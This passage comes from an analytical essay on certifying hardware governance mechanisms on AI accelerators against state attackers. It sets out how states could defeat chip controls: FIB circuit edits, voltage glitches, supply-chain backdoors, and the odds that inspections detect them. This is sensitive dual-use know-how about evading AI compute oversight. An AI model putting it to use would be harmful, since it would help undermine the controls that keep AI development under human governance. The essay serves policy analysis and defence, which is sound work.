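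ENISA notes that manufacturers generally control most of the second-hand market in such tools. That could stop a criminal from getting a machine, but it is a weak barrier for a government with its own chip industry. O'Gara and colleagues point out that semiconductor manufacturing needs the same failure-analysis methods that attackers use. They also report that FIBs and scanning electron microscopes are getting cheaper.

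A better defence of the table is that even a state has limited capacity. A machine editing accelerators isn't available for other intelligence work, and experienced operators are scarce. But a regulator has to count machines and hours to know how much this limits an attack.

### Years of work against three months of testing

The ratings add no points for time beyond four months, so Tarnovsky's six to nine months of work earn six points for time, the same as two years of work by 50 specialists would.

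Those specialists would put in 1,200 person-months, 400 times the three person-months ENISA expects for testing a new chip. A large team can lower the score, because the time factor measures elapsed time. If the team divides up the work and finishes in three weeks, an evaluator who rates those three weeks would give three points instead of six.

Evaluators can reply that they learn more in a month than an outsider would, because they have design files and open samples and can extrapolate from measurements. This works well for known methods, but it does not reveal an attack that nobody has thought of. About 80 evaluations missed the flaw behind EUCLEAK. A state may also have stolen the design files.

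Accelerators become outdated, which limits how long an attack can usefully take. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an older generation stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. That range is close to the three to five years after which ENISA suggests treating an attack on a smartcard as impractical. But a state laboratory can start work on the first chips sold, and much of what it learns may also apply to the next generation.

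### Secrets that a state can obtain

An attack gets points for secrecy on the assumption that the attacker will have trouble getting the design. At the highest level of secrecy, information needed for the attack is held only on highly secured computer systems, and the attack is rated "not practical".

Suppose the other factors total 22 points. The chip passes AVA_VAN.5 if attackers can't get the information. But an intelligence service that breaks into the computer system needs just the 22-point attack, which is only enough for AVA_VAN.3.

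The Critical+ grade rests on the assumption that someone would probably notice an insider helping an attacker. That assumption is weaker if the insider's employer is also cooperating. Auditors check that the foundry keeps outsiders away from the design, but this does not keep out a government that can give the foundry orders. Petrie assumes that states may take part in designing and manufacturing the chips, and that they may know of secret weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. An attacker who knows of such a weakness might not need a laser or a FIB.

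This failure is the easiest to correct. A regulator can treat the design as public, as the minimum scores proposed earlier do, and accept a lower total. A treaty might require the design to be published anyway, so that every side can check it for backdoors. Petrie and Aarne want their system to be open source for this reason.

### 500 chips and nine chips

For a production run of one million accelerators, ENISA's formula gives a "not practical" limit of 27,027 chips for devising an attack and 4,608 for repeating it. The lower caps of 2,000 and 500 apply instead, so an attack that uses up 500 chips for every success automatically goes into the highest band.

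At $30,000 each, 500 accelerators cost $15 million. Nobody would destroy that many to bypass the usage meter on one chip, so the rule gives a sensible result for meters. It fails for model weights, because one success yields a copy of the model and a state with 100,000 accelerators would lose only 0.5% of them.

At the other end of the scale, an attack that needs nine chips gets no points for samples. Nine smartcards cost very little, while nine accelerators cost $270,000. ENISA tells evaluators to consider the time and cost of obtaining samples, so an evaluator could argue for more points, but the table lists only quantities. It understates how hard it is for a small company to get nine accelerators and overstates how hard it is for a state to get 500, which it rates "not practical".

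### Throughput, the missing quantity

For a usage meter, a regulator needs to know how long an owner would take to free thousands of chips:

days = N·t / (k·y)

An attacker who wants N working chips needs N × t / (k × y) days, where t is the number of days one attempt occupies a station, k is the number of stations, and y is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a state wants 10,000 chips, has 40 stations, needs one day per attempt and succeeds half the time. It will need 10,000 × 1 / (40 × 0.5) = 500 days, and will ruin 10,000 chips in 20,000 attempts.

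The ruined chips cost $300 million at $30,000 each. Forty machines at €1 million each would cost €40 million, which is far less.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Case | Days for 10,000 working chips | Chips ruined |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 500 | 10,000 |
| 4 stations | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 stations | 50 | 10,000 |
| 90% of attempts succeed | 278 | 1,111 |
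| Each attempt takes a week | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Each chip needs 1,000 one-hour edits, and each edit works 99.9% of the time | About 28,300 | About 17,200 |

The first four cases get the same score in the smartcard table because forty stations of one type count as one, and both success rates need fewer than ten chips per success. If each attempt takes a week, the exploitation score rises by two or three points. The last case resembles Petrie's off-switch, in that a single failed edit ruins the chip. The attack would take 78 years instead of 500 days, but its exploitation score is only four or five points higher.

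The formula assumes that t and y stay constant. In practice, operators would get better. If they halved the time per attempt and raised the success rate to 75%, the original 500 days would shrink to 167.

### Do attacks on single chips scale?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides attackers into three tiers. Companies mostly attack firmware and licence checks. Well-resourced groups outside government can also use power analysis and voltage glitches. States can edit circuits, place probes inside chips and reverse-engineer whole designs.

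Ansari argues that these state attacks "do not scale" because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible even for a very capable attacker, but gives no figures for this. Petrie and Aarne, by contrast, warn that a state openly breaking a treaty could make such attacks routine. They say feasibility would depend on the success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost of each modification, but they don't put numbers on these either.

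On these numbers, each side is right about a different kind of chip, and the chip's design matters at least as much as the size of the laboratory. If one edit removes an accelerator's restrictions, the state in the example gets 10,000 working chips in less than a year and a half and uses up two chips for each. It pays about twice the normal price, plus the cost of the laboratory, which a country that cannot legally buy unrestricted accelerators might accept. If each chip needs 1,000 edits, the work takes longer than the chips stay useful, as Ansari expects.

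A state laboratory can also use its most expensive methods on a few chips to look for a cheaper attack on the rest. Reverse-engineering the circuit might reveal a flaw that software or a voltage glitch can exploit. If the glitch takes ten minutes per chip and always works, 40 stations can free 10,000 chips in less than two days. Petrie and Aarne expect a state to exploit any flaw in the mechanism's logic across its whole fleet.

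Ansari doubts that the off-switch is well protected against such attacks. The budget of about 40,000 transistors for each security block could be tight once engineers add glitch detectors and defences against power analysis. Power analysis matters less for Petrie's main design, because its blocks store no secret key, but glitches could affect every version.

### Backdoors

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. An attacker who inserts a backdoor during design, fabrication or packaging can reach every chip in a production run. The attacker then needs almost no time per chip, and every attempt succeeds.

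Attack-potential ratings do not cover backdoors. A laboratory rates the attacks it finds, and testing would almost certainly not trigger a circuit that reacts only to one secret 128-bit number. A chip with such a backdoor could receive a valid certificate at AVA_VAN.5. The scheme also audits development and production sites, but these audits work best when the developer wants to keep attackers out.

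*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains why finished chips are very difficult to check. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers, and no known technique can image them without destroying the chip. Inspectors also can't prove that two chips are identical, so even after examining dozens, they can't vouch for the next one.

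Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of chips. If every chip contains the backdoor, one specimen is enough, provided the analysts recognise the backdoor. If only one chip in 1,000 contains it, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including an affected chip. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000 chips, worth $90 million.

The danger also depends on who makes the accelerators. TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the only companies making the most advanced logic chips as of 2023, according to Ansari. A state that imports accelerators would have to infiltrate one of these companies or a supplier, whereas a state that makes its own under a treaty controls every step. Petrie and Aarne warn that even in joint development, a participating state could build in subtle electrical weaknesses to exploit later. Ansari's ranking of the threats is therefore more convincing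 for treaties than for export controls.

Designers could put the governance mechanism on a separate, simpler chip. Harack and colleagues note that analysts can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features. But Petrie relies on very small features to make FIB editing difficult. A chip that is easier to inspect may therefore also be easier for its owner to alter, and would depend more on a strong enclosure.

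### Attacks that leave traces

The risk of detection does not affect the smartcard score either. A voltage glitch that leaves no marks and a probing attack that leaves a hole in the package can both score 31, although a state secretly violating a treaty would much prefer the glitch.

Ansari argues that against states, hardware should aim for tamper evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. A country's attack on its own chips should leave evidence that someone can find later.

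Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. They found only four devices certified at the highest FIPS 140 level, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these, but researchers have broken an older IBM device. Attackers can apparently also defeat some tamper-evident seals from the Cold War.

A chip that stops responding can be evidence too. Harack and colleagues describe liveness pings, which are cryptographic challenges that hardware must answer every few seconds. In the 500-day example, 40 chips would be unresponsive at any moment, and 20 more would stop responding permanently each day. An attacker who had copied a chip's key could answer in its place. But if each chip has its own key, a physical attack to extract it would probably take the chip offline first.

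### What could replace or supplement the scores

Certification bodies could add bands above "high", for example at 41 and 51 points. This would require few changes, because laboratories could keep the same factors and tests. However, many of the extra points would come from experts, machines and secrets that a state may already have. The table would also need levels for several years of work and for much more expensive equipment. Experts would struggle to calibrate these levels, since states don't publish their attacks.

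Measuring throughput would help more. The laboratory would report the time per attempt and the success rate, and the regulator would choose the number of chips and stations. Laboratories often estimate exploitation without repeating an attack, so measuring throughput would add work and ruin many accelerators. If the true success rate is about 50%, a laboratory needs roughly 96 attempts to measure it to within ten percentage points, and the chips alone would cost $2.9 million.

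A smaller trial would often be good enough. With 20 attempts, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, and the estimate in the example would range from about 350 to 900 days. That is imprecise, but it is enough to distinguish an attack that would take a year or two from one that would take a week or a century. The chips would cost $600,000. The regulator would still have to guess how many stations the state has and allow for operators improving with practice.

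Government laboratories could do some of this testing. They have tools and staff similar to the attacker's and can keep testing for years. But a government laboratory that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it against another country's chips. Other governments would also have little reason to trust its results. Under a treaty, each side could attack the same design in its own laboratory, although each would be tempted to conceal the flaws it could exploit.

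Private testers have fewer such reasons to stay silent, but they are unlikely to match a state's equipment. Gekker and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, and the leaders ranked specifications for the most demanding attack tests second for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could benefit the company.

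Tamper evidence combined with inspections addresses a different weakness of the scores, because it makes a large attack risky even if each chip is easy to alter. Harack and colleagues think it is infeasible to inspect every chip frequently, since millions are already in use. They think random inspections are feasible, as are repeat inspections after maintenance or at another state's request.

An estimate of how fast a state can alter chips can help plan these inspections. Suppose a state owns 100,000 accelerators and alters 20 working chips a day, as in the example. At the end of each month, inspectors examine 60 chips at random and recognise any tampering. They have a 30% chance of finding at least one altered chip in the first month, 89% within three months and 97% within four, by which time the state has altered 2,400. With 400 stations, the state could alter 6,000 chips in the first month,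 but the inspectors would have a 98% chance of catching it that month.

These inspections do little against an attack that needs only one chip. Harack and colleagues give the example of a single modified device that gets inside a protected group of accelerators and reads large amounts of unencrypted data.

Inspections also end if the state expels the inspectors. Other governments would then need to know how quickly it could free its chips. In the original example, the state would have about 600 working chips after a month and 7,300 after a year.
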